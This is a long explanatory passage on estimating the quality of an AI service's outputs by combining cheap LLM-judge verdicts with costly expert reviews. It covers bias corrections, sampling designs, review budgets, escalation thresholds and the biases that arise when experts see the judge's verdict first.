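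Errors in an answer key also tend to lower scores. They mark correct answers wrong but seldom mark wrong answers right, because few wrong answers match the one in the key. Adding more problems with the same share of errors therefore doesn't remove this bias. Stronger models lose more points. If a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores about 81%, and one that can solve 30% scores about 27%.

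Physics benchmarks have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. The reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 expert-written questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and excluded one. Some repairs corrected a wrong answer, and others added a missing assumption. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

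On four of the benchmarks, the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. For three of these, they attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the benchmark or its automatic grader and four to the model. The auditors had selected the cases where a flaw was most likely, so this 97% rate doesn't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. They also could not find wrong answer keys that the model happened to match, so the audit would mostly find mistakes that had lowered the model's score.

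OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar limitation. It covered only 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. The audit found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of those 138, or about 16% of the full benchmark.

These audits show that expert-made references can contain many errors even after review. They don't give the overseer a value of e. Estimating it would require auditing the experts' verdicts on the service's own outputs against a reference more reliable than ordinary expert review. The overseer therefore faces the same problem as in measuring the judge's bias, but at greater expense.

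### Reviewers who see the AI's verdict first

Experts can also take on a judge's bias. The physics auditors saw the model's responses as they checked each question. This may have helped them notice errors in the answer key, but it could also have persuaded them that a wrong response was right. Ansari and colleagues did not test for this.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people can check an AI answer that they have already seen. They recruited 106 freelancers, who were not specialists, and gave them 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The participants worked through four steps:

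1. They stated how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and learned that the model was right most of the time but not always.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability.

Half of the participants also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. The participants' final accuracy was 74% without the guidance and 73% with it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer from the model.

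Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for it. The guidance was of limited use. Experts examined the guiding questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

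The experiment had no group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so we cannot tell how much seeing it lowered participants' accuracy. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the effect may be weaker in experts, who can check an answer more easily.

In an earlier experiment with 192 people, those who talked to a model before answering were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who first read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. In their extended version (2025), Recchia and colleagues report that reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

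Suppose the expert in the worked example would make no mistakes alone but accepts half of the judge's mistakes after seeing its verdicts. The expert then flags 11.75% of outputs, and the judge appears to be only 1.75 points too high. From that difference, the overseer would calculate a break-even budget of about $5,870. The correct budget, which allows for the expert's bias, is about $1,960. If the expert accepted all the judge's mistakes, the judge would appear to have no bias.

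An overseer can avoid this by asking experts for their verdict before they see the judge's, as Meta does when a judge and a person independently label the same conversation. Independent verdicts matter most for measuring the judge. When the goal is to make the right decision about an output, showing the expert both verdicts may help. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI systems together usually did better than either alone if the people were more accurate than the AI, and otherwise usually did worse than the AI alone.

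### What experts can do about their mistakes

Experts can explain and defend a verdict, and sometimes change it. The GDPval experts wrote detailed justifications, which let the researchers see why a deliverable had lost. An LLM judge can also explain its verdicts, but GPT-4o's explanations in the code review study sometimes contradicted the verdicts it gave.

Discussion can also show that an apparent error isn't one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-written questions, used several reviewers and let question writers respond to objections. This process gave a disagreement rate of about 18% on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had counted as disagreement. Some of the objections may still have been correct, since a question writer can persuade reviewers to accept a wrong answer.

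Experts can revise the standard for grading answers as well as their verdicts on them. The physicists who found an ambiguous question could add the missing assumption, and the maintainers of FrontierMath could correct an answer instead of discarding the problem. An AI-assisted review helped find the FrontierMath errors, but people decided which of its objections were valid.

For some target judgments, the experts' considered decision is itself the standard. Whether a code change is acceptable to a project, for example, depends largely on what its maintainers want. They can't all be wrong about that after full reflection, whereas a mathematical problem has a right answer even if every mathematician who checks it is wrong. Each maintainer can still be wrong on a first reading, as METR's maintainers may have been when they rejected changes that their own projects had already accepted.

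With a target of this kind, e is the distance between a quick review and the verdict the experts would reach after more thought or discussion. *JHealthBench-L* gives some idea of that distance. Two physicians had an agreement score of 0.756 with each other, but scored 0.858 and 0.898 against a final set of verdicts that settled their differences. Part of the higher agreement is automatic, because the final verdicts were developed from the physicians' own. A judge could still be closer to the final verdicts than one hurried physician is, but only the experts can decide what those verdicts are.

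An overseer can also hold an expert responsible for a decision. A physician who approves a chatbot's advice can lose their licence over it, while an LLM judge faces no comparable penalty. That risk may make the physician more careful, but it does not guarantee less bias. Accountability is a reason to have a physician approve advice that could seriously harm someone, even if the LLM judge estimates the chatbot's error rate more accurately.

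## Correcting cheap judgments with a small sample of expert reviews

The comparisons so far are between spending the whole budget on the judge and spending it all on expert review, but using both is often better. The judge checks many outputs, experts review a random sample of them, and the overseer uses the differences between their verdicts on that sample to correct the judge's flag rate.

A corrected estimate keeps any bias the experts have, so for simplicity the worked example here returns to an expert who is always right.

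### Subtracting the measured bias

The simplest correction is prediction-powered inference, which takes its name from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). If a verdict of "bad" counts as 1 and "good" as 0, the formula is

corrected estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (expert − judge) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of the stream. In a random sample of 100 outputs, it flags 14 and the expert finds 11 bad ones. The expert's rate is 3 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 10.5%.

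Let p be the judge's average flag rate and θ the true rate of bad outputs. The first term averages p. The second averages θ − p, because the reviewed outputs are a random sample of the stream. They add up to θ whatever p is, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for random samples of any size from the same stream.

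The judge's accuracy affects how precise the estimate is. With N judge checks and n expert reviews, the variance is

s²/N + d²/n

where s² is the variance of the judge's verdicts and d² is the variance of the differences between expert and judge. The first term almost vanishes when the judge checks many outputs. In the worked example, d² is 0.0538, compared with 0.09 for the expert's verdicts alone, because the expert and the judge agree on 94.5% of outputs and the difference there is zero. A hundred reviews therefore give a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 3.0.

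An overseer with $2,000 could not afford enough reviews to show that the judge was biased. The corrected estimate doesn't require showing this. It uses the same rough measurement of the bias and is still more precise than the hundred expert verdicts alone.

### Double sampling

This design takes a cheap measurement of every case and a costly one of a random subset. Statisticians call it double sampling, or two-stage sampling. Kim applies it to LLM judges by treating the verdicts experts would have given on unreviewed outputs as missing data.

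In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed estimating an average from incomplete data by weighting each observed case by one divided by its chance of being observed. In 1994, James Robins and colleagues combined such weights with predictions of the missing values. The combined estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are correct. An overseer decides which outputs experts review and so knows the weights exactly, which makes the estimate valid even if the predictions, here the judge's verdicts, are poor.

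*Prediction-Powered Inference* acknowledges that its estimator already existed in many forms. In 2018, Arun Chaganty and colleagues used an essentially equivalent method to correct automatic scores for machine-written text. According to Dorner and colleagues, that method made human labels only about 10% more efficient with the scores available then.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

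The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which were given in the earlier example. In practice, the overseer has to estimate them from expert reviews, and the correction magnifies any error in the estimates because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A random sample of 100 outputs would also contain only about ten bad ones from which to estimate sensitivity.

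Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, subtracting the measured bias always gives a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction based on the same reviews. They also examine a third method, which adjusts how much the judge counts:

corrected estimate = expert's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain subtraction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If the judge checks many outputs, the best value in the example is about 0.66, the difference between the share of flagged outputs that are bad (67%) and the share of passed outputs that are bad (1%). If the sample happens to contain one percentage point more flagged outputs than the stream, it probably also contains about 0.66 points too many bad ones, so the formula subtracts that amount.

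The table compares the methods when 100 expert reviews and unlimited judge checks are available. The weaker judge catches only 60% of bad outputs, which gives it a score of 0.55, like the lower of the two results Luo and Gao reported.

| Standard error (points) | Judge in the example | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts alone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Subtraction | 2.3 | 2.9 |
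| Adjusted subtraction | 2.0 | 2.5 |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the expert verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the correction is never more precise than expert verdicts alone, whatever the share of bad outputs. If both are 90%, it is more precise only when between 17% and 83% of outputs are bad. For the judge in the example, the range is 7.6% to 86.5%.

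This condition explains why none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was worth correcting, but it applies only to the Rogan-Gladen formula. With the best λ, adjusted subtraction is never less precise than expert verdicts alone, because λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. A judge that fails Lee and colleagues' test may therefore still be useful with a different correction.

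Which outputs are used to measure the error rates also matters. Lee and colleagues show how to divide the reviews between good and bad outputs, starting from a small pilot sample. In the example, their rule gives about 82 good and 18 bad outputs, which is about as precise as a random sample. An even split would raise the standard error to 3.3 points because it measures the false-alarm rate on too few good outputs, and that rate matters most when so many outputs in the stream are good.

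### Using an old sample on a new stream

The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when the overseer reuses old reviews and only the rate of bad outputs has changed. In the earlier example, the true rate fell from 10% to 4% and the judge's flag rate fell to 8.4%. The table shows what each method would then report if the reviews from before the fall had measured everything exactly:

| Method | Estimate when the true rate is 4% |
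|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 4.0% |
| Subtraction | 4.9% |
| Adjusted subtraction | 6.7% |

The method that is most precise with a fresh sample of expert reviews does worst when the true rate has changed since the reviews, because it relies most on the experts' old average. Lee and colleagues simulated this by keeping the true rate at 50% and varying the rate in the reviewed sample from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased.

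That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates have changed too. In simulations by Fiedler, a judge scored 0.3 on one system's outputs and up to 0.6 on another's. At the largest gap, a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both systems was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. With separate reviews for each system, the intervals from adjusted subtraction contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time. Fiedler concludes that sharing reviews often can't deliver its full saving, because an overseer needs reviews of each system to know whether sharing is safe.

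Separate reviews also prevent the earlier reversal, in which the judge ranked version B below version A. With 100 reviews of each version, adjusted subtraction gives an estimate centred on the true difference of 2 points. Its standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 4.0 for expert verdicts alone. That is still larger than the difference, so the overseer could not be confident which version was better.

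### How many outputs to send to experts

More expert reviews make the correction more precise but leave less money for judge checks. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best balance. Their method has the judge check every output and sends each one to an expert with probability π. Let V be the variance of expert verdicts and M the average squared difference between expert and judge, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the share of outputs on which they disagree. The average cost per output and the variance it contributes are

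cost = c + πC

variance = (V − M) + M/π

With a budget B, the overseer can check B/(c + πC) outputs, so the mean squared error is the product of these two expressions divided by B. Multiplying them out leaves two terms that depend on π. One, πC(V − M), grows with the share sent to experts, and the other, cM/π, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

π = √((c/C) · M/(V − M))

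The best share of items to send for expert review is higher when the judge disagrees with experts more often, and lower when an expert review costs more relative to a judge check. It does not depend on the budget.

In the example, c/C is 0.001, M is 0.055 and V is 0.09, so π is about 4%. With a budget of $2,000, the judge checks about 2,460 outputs for $49, and the rest of the money pays for experts to review about 98 of them. The typical error is 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 for experts alone. The overseer gives up two or three expert reviews to pay for the judge and gets an estimate as accurate as $3,100 of expert review alone would give.

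| Budget | Experts alone | Judge alone | Judge with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 90.0 | 12.4 | 57.8 |
| $500 | 36.0 | 12.3 | 23.1 |
| $940 | 19.1 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| $1,467 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| $2,000 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| $10,000 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 1.2 |

The figures are mean squared errors in squared points. The corrected estimate is more accurate than expert verdicts alone at every budget, and more accurate than the uncorrected judge above about $940. Without correction, the judge was the best choice up to $1,467, so correction lowers that limit by roughly a third. Below $940, the overseer can afford fewer than about 46 reviews, and the correction adds more random error than it removes in bias.

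The overseer can improve further by replacing each verdict with the probability that the output is bad, 67% for a flag and about 1% for a pass. This has the same effect as adjusting λ. The best share falls to 2.8%, the error at $2,000 falls to 2.1 points, and correction becomes worthwhile above about $700. But the overseer needs expert verdicts from the same kind of stream to find those probabilities.

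Plain subtraction stops helping if the judge disagrees with experts too often. Under the formula, the overseer should send everything to experts if M is at least V·C/(C + c), which is almost V when the judge costs much less than an expert. With the example's error rates, M reaches this threshold when fewer than about 5.6% of outputs are bad. If only 1% are bad, the judge disagrees with the expert on 5% of outputs, and measuring those disagreements is harder than counting the bad outputs directly.

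*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) derives a policy for collecting labels on a budget to rank several models from people's preferences between pairs of answers.

### Reviewing doubtful verdicts more often

Expert reviews are more informative for outputs the judge is likely to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of review is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output. If this probability would exceed 100%, the expert always reviews the output. The formula divides each measured difference by the output's chance of review, as in Horvitz and Thompson's method, so the estimate stays unbiased.

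The judge in the example returns only "flag" or "pass". A third of its flags are wrong, compared with 1.2% of its passes, so the best plan is to review 9.8% of flagged outputs and 1.8% of passed ones. With $2,000, experts would review about 44 flagged outputs and 53 passed ones, and the typical error would fall from 2.4 points to 1.8.

Experts still have to review some of the passed outputs. If they reviewed only the flagged ones, they could remove the false alarms but would never find a miss, and the estimate would settle at 9% instead of 10%. Even under the best plan, more than half of all possible samples would contain no misses. Each miss the experts found would raise the estimate by about 1.6 points, because it represents 55 passed outputs. The estimate is right on average, but often about a point too low and sometimes much too high.

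### Savings on real data

To test these rules, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. For the cheap rater, they fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on comparisons between other models, and they used the same comparisons to set the sampling rule in advance. The rule based on the cheap rater's uncertainty reached a typical error of 0.05 with only about 40% of the budget required when using the expensive rater alone.

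However, the expensive rater was also a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verdict was the majority of ten judgments. Gemma had learned to predict those verdicts. The result shows how much a cheap model can save when it imitates a more expensive one, so the 60% cost saving may not apply to human review.

Another test did use human labels, for whether an answer was correct and supported by the document it cited. The researchers labelled all of the first 200 examples to set the sampling rule. Targeting uncertain cases and choosing cases at random both improved on human labels alone, but targeting was only slightly better. A rule based on the cheap rater's actual mistakes often did much better on their datasets, which suggests that models are poor at estimating their own uncertainty. In the worked example, 200 initial reviews would cost $4,000, twice the budget, although they would also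 count towards the estimate.

### A ceiling on the savings

However many outputs the judge checks, the expert sample limits the precision of the corrected estimate. Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit as a factor: how many times more expert verdicts an overseer without the judge would need for the same precision. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the expert's verdicts, the factor is at most

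1/(1 − ρ²)

They prove that no unbiased method can exceed this ceiling when experts review a random sample and the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. Adjusted subtraction approaches the ceiling as the number of judge checks grows. In the example, ρ² is 0.557 and the ceiling is 2.26, so 100 expert reviews combined with the judge can be worth at most 226 expert reviews without it.

The main result concerns judges that are no more accurate than the system they judge. If the judge agrees with experts on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the system produces good ones, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. A judge that passes everything is wrong as often as the system produces a bad output, and it provides no information. A judge with the same error rate can do better by catching every bad output and wrongly flagging one good output for each bad one. Half of its flags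 are then correct, and its maximum factor approaches 2 when bad outputs are rare.

The example's ceiling of 2.26 does not contradict this limit, because the judge is more accurate than the service. The judge agrees with the expert on 94.5% of outputs, while 90% of the service's outputs are good. For such judges, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit of 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by that of the system it judges. Here ε is 0.55, so the limit is about 3.6.

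With the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, the ceiling depends on how good the service is:

| Bad outputs | Judge's wrong verdicts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1% | 1.15 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.69 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.26 |
| 20% | 6.0% | 3.06 |

As the service improves, the same judge saves fewer expert reviews. Once fewer than about 5.3% of outputs are bad, the judge is wrong more often than the service, and it can reduce the number of expert reviews needed by at most a factor of 2.

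High agreement between a judge and an expert doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of expert reviews needed. If 10% of outputs are bad and a judge flags 10% at random, it agrees with the expert on 82% of outputs and its flag rate is correct on average. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the expert's, so they can't make the estimate of the share of bad outputs more precise. The overseer can't know in advance that the judge's bias is zero, and measuring that bias takes as many reviews as estimating the share directly.

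Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling for real judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions. On MMLU, the ceiling exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below 2. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it came close to 2 for some models but never exceeded it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts consistently raised the ceiling. When Llama 3.1 405B judged this way, the ceiling rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues also report that earlier studies rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%, and never by as much as 100%.

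They describe several ways around the factor-two limit:

- Judging may be much easier than doing the task.
- Developers may have enough data to train a specialised judge, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did with Gemma.
- The system under test may be a weaker model that a company uses because it costs less to run.
- Experts may review some kinds of output more often than others, although in their tests this rarely saved more than a factor of two compared with sampling the same groups without a judge.

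In the example, when experts review flagged outputs more often than passed ones, $2,000 buys the precision that would cost about $5,750 with expert review alone. This 2.9-fold gain exceeds the ceiling of 2.26, which applies only to random samples. The gain is large because the judge's flags are almost thirty times as likely to be wrong as its passes.

### Planning the number of reviews

Kim turns the same mathematics into a way to plan an evaluation. The overseer first works out n*, the number of reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge. If the judge checks N outputs and experts review a share π of them, the corrected estimate has the same precision when

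N/n* = 1 + (1/π − 1)(1 − ρ²)

As the number of judge checks, N, grows, the number of expert reviews needed falls towards a lower limit of n* × (1 − ρ²). In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, so the limit is 60. With 2,000 judge checks, 65 expert reviews are enough.

Suppose the overseer in the worked example wants a standard error of one percentage point. Experts alone would need 900 reviews.

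| Judge checks | Expert reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | $18,000 |
| 5,000 | 443 | $8,960 |
| 14,600 | 413 | $8,550 |
| 100,000 | 401 | $10,020 |

The first 5,000 checks halve the cost, but further checks soon stop being worthwhile for estimating a rate, even with a cheap judge. For example, going from 14,600 to 100,000 checks saves 12 expert reviews, worth $240, but costs another $1,708. Checks that the overseer already needs for screening the stream add no cost.

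If the judge is more reliable on some kinds of output, experts should review fewer of those. Kim considers 1,000 outputs, half of a kind where ρ² is 0.8 and half of a kind where it is 0.3. To match 200 expert reviews, the best plan uses 33 reviews of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. Across the cases Kim examined, the saving was at most 12.9%, and it was just over 2% when the two values were 0.6 and 0.3. These savings are smaller than the one from reviewing flagged outputs more often because Kim assumes that expert verdicts vary as much within one kind as within the other. In the worked example, expert verdicts on passed outputs vary very little because most of those outputs are good.

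The plan depends on ρ², which the overseer has to estimate from a pilot study. If the estimate was 0.7 when the true value was 0.557, the overseer would collect about 270 reviews instead of 400, and the standard error would be 1.2 points instead of 1.0. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying several. Even a modest ρ² saves some reviews, so an overseer can use a judge this way without requiring it to reach a fixed level of agreement.

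### When the overseer knows roughly how often the judge errs

Unbiased corrections ignore what the overseer knew about the judge before the reviews. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* can use that knowledge to set limits on the judge's error rates. To analyse how much harm wrong limits do, the paper considers an overseer who assumes a fixed value for each error rate.

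When bad outputs are rare, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate affects the estimate much more than an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. In the example, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimate by about 1.1 points if it is in the false-alarm rate and by about 0.1 points if it is in the sensitivity.

The paper also derives a crossover like the break-even budget. The assumed error rates give the better estimate until there are enough expert reviews for adjusted subtraction, which is unbiased, to become more accurate. If judge checks are plentiful and the overseer knows the judge's sensitivity but is off by one percentage point on its false-alarm rate, that takes about 356 expert reviews. If the overseer is off by two points, it takes only 89.

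In the paper's standard procedure, the limits widen automatically when there are few reviews. The largest gains came from grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately in each group. When Llama 3.3 70B judged whether another model's responses were unsafe and there were few expert labels, mean squared error fell by more than 30% with grouping and by about 9% without it.

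The overseer can also combine a new sample with earlier audits. In the earlier example, audits of five similar judges suggested that the new judge's flag rate was 3.2 points too high, give or take 2.3. The 98 expert reviews measure the bias about as precisely, so the overseer can give the two sources roughly equal weight. If the new judge comes from the same population as the other five, this reduces the typical error at $2,000 from 2.4 points to about 1.8. If its bias is unlike theirs, about half of the difference between its true bias and the predicted 3.2 points remains as error in the estimate.

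## Choosing which cases an expert sees

A corrected estimate gives the overseer a better figure for the whole stream, but it does not change the decision on any output that the judge has misjudged. An expert has to look at the output to correct that decision. Escalation means sending some cases from the judge to an expert, and its value depends on which cases the overseer selects.

### What a review is worth

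A review is worth the expected cost of the mistake it could prevent. As before, a miss costs $100 and blocking a good output costs $5. Without a review, an overseer releases or blocks the output, whichever costs less on average. An expert who is always right would eliminate that cost, so a review is worth most at the 4.8% threshold, where releasing and blocking both cost $4.76 on average. A review costs $20, so no output in the worked example is worth escalating, however unsure the judge is.

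Escalating every flagged output to an expert is worthwhile only if blocking a good output costs more than $60. The judge flags 13.5% of outputs and each review costs $20, so escalation costs an average of $2.70 per output in the stream. It rescues the good outputs that the judge flagged, which are 4.5% of the stream, so each rescue costs $2.70 / 0.045, or $60. Escalation doesn't catch any bad outputs that the judge passed, because the expert never sees them.

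Finding the misses is much more expensive. Only about 1.2% of the outputs the monitor passes are bad, so an expert who reviews them at random has to read about 87 to find one. That review costs $1,730, far more than the $100 mistake it prevents.

The judge still saves a great deal of expert time compared with unguided review. Azevedo derives the share of outputs that reviewers must check to reach a quality target:

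share to check = (target − original quality) / ((1 − original quality) × share of errors caught)

If a system is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see, they have to check 85% of its outputs to raise accuracy to 80%. The service in the worked example is right 90% of the time. To raise that to 99%, experts who caught every error would have to check 90% of the outputs, at $18 per output. The judge flags 13.5% of the outputs, and these include 90% of the bad ones.

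### Flagged, doubtful and random cases

The overseer can have experts review the outputs the judge flags, the outputs it is unsure about, or a random sample. To compare these designs, suppose that blocking a good output costs $100, the same as missing a bad one, perhaps because a customer cannot continue without the blocked output.

A $20 review is then worth buying for any output with a 20% to 80% chance of being bad. Below 20%, releasing the output costs less on average than reviewing it, and above 80%, blocking it costs less. To find the outputs worth reviewing, the overseer needs the judge's scores, not only its verdicts. The table uses the earlier bell curves for the scores and includes the price of the judge.

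| Design | Outputs reviewed | Misses | Good outputs blocked | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the judge, no review | 0% | 1.0% | 4.5% | $5.52 |
| Review a random sample | 13.5% | 0.9% | 3.9% | $7.48 |
| Review every flagged output | 13.5% | 1.0% | 0% | $3.72 |
| Reset the threshold, no review | 0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | $3.61 |
| Review doubtful outputs | 6.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | $2.77 |

Random review is the worst way to correct individual mistakes, because 94.5% of the judge's verdicts are already right. Reviewing doubtful outputs costs the least and takes less than half as many reviews as checking every flag. Adjusting the judge's threshold to suit the new costs is slightly cheaper than reviewing every flag at the old threshold. An overseer should therefore choose a good threshold before paying experts to correct the judge's verdicts.

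All the doubtful outputs in this example score above the judge's original threshold, so an expert who reviews them sees only outputs that the judge would have flagged, and not all of those. The design also depends on the judge's probabilities being accurate, because nobody reviews an output that the judge is confidently wrong about.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a way to set the confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their judges compare two answers to the same prompt, and the target judgment is the preference of the majority of human annotators. The user chooses a level of agreement, such as 90%, and the method accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough to meet it:

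1. The user collects a calibration set, a few hundred comparisons with known human preferences.
2. Each judge evaluates the calibration set and gives a confidence for every verdict.
3. Starting from the strictest confidence threshold, the method counts how often the confident verdicts disagree with the annotators. It then calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance.
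4. The method lowers the threshold step by step and stops at the last value where this upper limit is still within the user's tolerance.
5. On new comparisons, the cheapest judge goes first. If its confidence is below its threshold, a stronger judge takes over. If none of the judges is confident enough, the method abstains.

The allowance for chance in the third step makes the method much stricter. Suppose the user wants 90% agreement and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target, and 200 calibration verdicts are above the threshold. With 20 disagreements, agreement within the sample would be 90%, but the method allows only 14. With fewer than 22 verdicts above the threshold, the method could not accept the threshold even if all of them were right.

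Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, from weakest to strongest. They aimed for 90% agreement and repeated the test 1,000 times with different calibration sets of 500 comparisons. The method reached the target in 90.8% of runs, as the theory predicts. GPT-4 never reached it when judging every comparison. When they picked the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the calibration set, without allowing for chance, GPT-4 reached the target in only 47.5% of runs.

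In exchange, the method gave no verdict on 44% of the summary comparisons. It also gave none on 37% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, where the target was 85%. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the Chatbot Arena verdicts, and the two cheaper models gave the rest.

### How the judges estimate their confidence

The guarantee holds even with a poor measure of confidence, but the method then abstains more often. Jung and colleagues found that judges' usual confidence measures were far too high. On one benchmark, the probability that GPT-4 assigned to its own verdict differed from its actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average.

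They replaced this with simulated annotators. The judge gets a few examples of one annotator's preferences and predicts that person's choice, then does the same for several other annotators. Its confidence is the average probability these predictions give to the winning answer. This cut GPT-4's average gap to 9.5 points and Mistral-7B's from 37 to 7.5.

Most of GPT-4's improvement seems to come from seeing examples and averaging several predictions, rather than from imitating real people. When the researchers gave it the same examples with random preferences attached, the gap was still only 11.3 points.

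The method abstained more often on comparisons that people also found difficult. On average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority where the method gave a verdict, and 81.5% did where it abstained. Abstaining on difficult cases is sensible, but an overseer who escalates them is sending people the cases where a single human verdict is less reliable.

### What the guarantee covers

*Trust or Escalate* promises agreement with human annotators, so its verdicts can repeat any mistake that most annotators make. It assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the cases the judges will later see. Jung and colleagues tested the method with this assumption broken, calibrating on answers from some chatbots and evaluating answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly more abstentions. But all the answers came from Chatbot Arena, and none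 of the chatbots had learned to exploit the judges.

The promised agreement rate is also an average over all accepted verdicts, so it may hide a weakness in one kind. The judge in the worked example agrees with the expert on 94.5% of outputs. A target of 90% would let it decide everything, even though a third of its flags are wrong. A target of 98% would restrict it to its passes, which are right 98.8% of the time. Experts would then review all the flags, at $2.70 per output, but they still wouldn't see any of the bad outputs the judge passed.

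An overseer could calibrate passes separately, but this takes many reviews when misses are rare. To show with 90% confidence that at most 2% of passed outputs are bad, experts would have to review at least 114 of them and find no misses, at a cost of $2,280. Even though the true figure is 1.2%, a sample of 114 would contain no misses only about one time in four.

The savings that Jung and colleagues report are on judges. With a target of 80% on Chatbot Arena, their strongest set of judges cost 78.5% less than having GPT-4 compare everything, and a set without GPT-4 cost 87.4% less. These figures use one simulated annotator per judge. With five per judge and a target of 85%, the method cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 once.

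The experiments did not include a human stage, which would account for most of the cost. The stronger set of judges abstained on 22.4% of comparisons and the weaker set on 31.7%. If experts settled those cases at $20 each, they would add an average of $4.48 per comparison with the stronger set and $6.34 with the weaker one. At two cents per GPT-4 call, using the weaker judges would save less than a fifth of a cent per comparison in judging fees. When an expert costs a thousand times as much as a judge, a better judge that abstains less is usually worth the higher price.

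### How abstention can distort a comparison

Dorner and colleagues object that abstaining can introduce a new bias if a judge abstains more often on one system's good or bad outputs than on another's. Consider versions A and B of the service again, where 10% of A's outputs and 8% of B's are bad. A's mistakes are subtle, so the judge abstains on 60% of A's bad outputs and 10% of its good ones. B's mistakes are obvious, and the judge abstains on 10% of B's bad outputs and 10% of its good ones.

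Suppose also that every verdict the judge gives is correct. Among the outputs with a verdict, 4.7% of A's and 8% of B's are bad, so A looks much better although it is worse. No guarantee of agreement would reveal this, because agreement is perfect.

The distortion disappears if experts review every output on which the judge abstained (15% of A's and 10% of B's) and the overseer includes their verdicts. Reviewing a random sample of these outputs also works if the overseer weights the verdicts using Horvitz and Thompson's method. Leaving the abstentions out is safe only if they are unrelated to quality, and the overseer cannot check that without reviewing some of them.

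### Why reviewing only flags misleads the overseer

The misses that stay hidden when experts review only flagged outputs also distort the overseer's picture of the judge.

Epidemiologists call this problem verification bias. A definitive diagnosis may require surgery or an expensive scan, so doctors seek one mostly for patients who screened positive. If researchers calculate the screening test's accuracy from only patients with a definitive diagnosis, they leave out most of the people the test wrongly cleared, so it appears to miss fewer cases than it does. The test also appears to raise false alarms more often than it does, because most of the healthy people with negative results are left out too.

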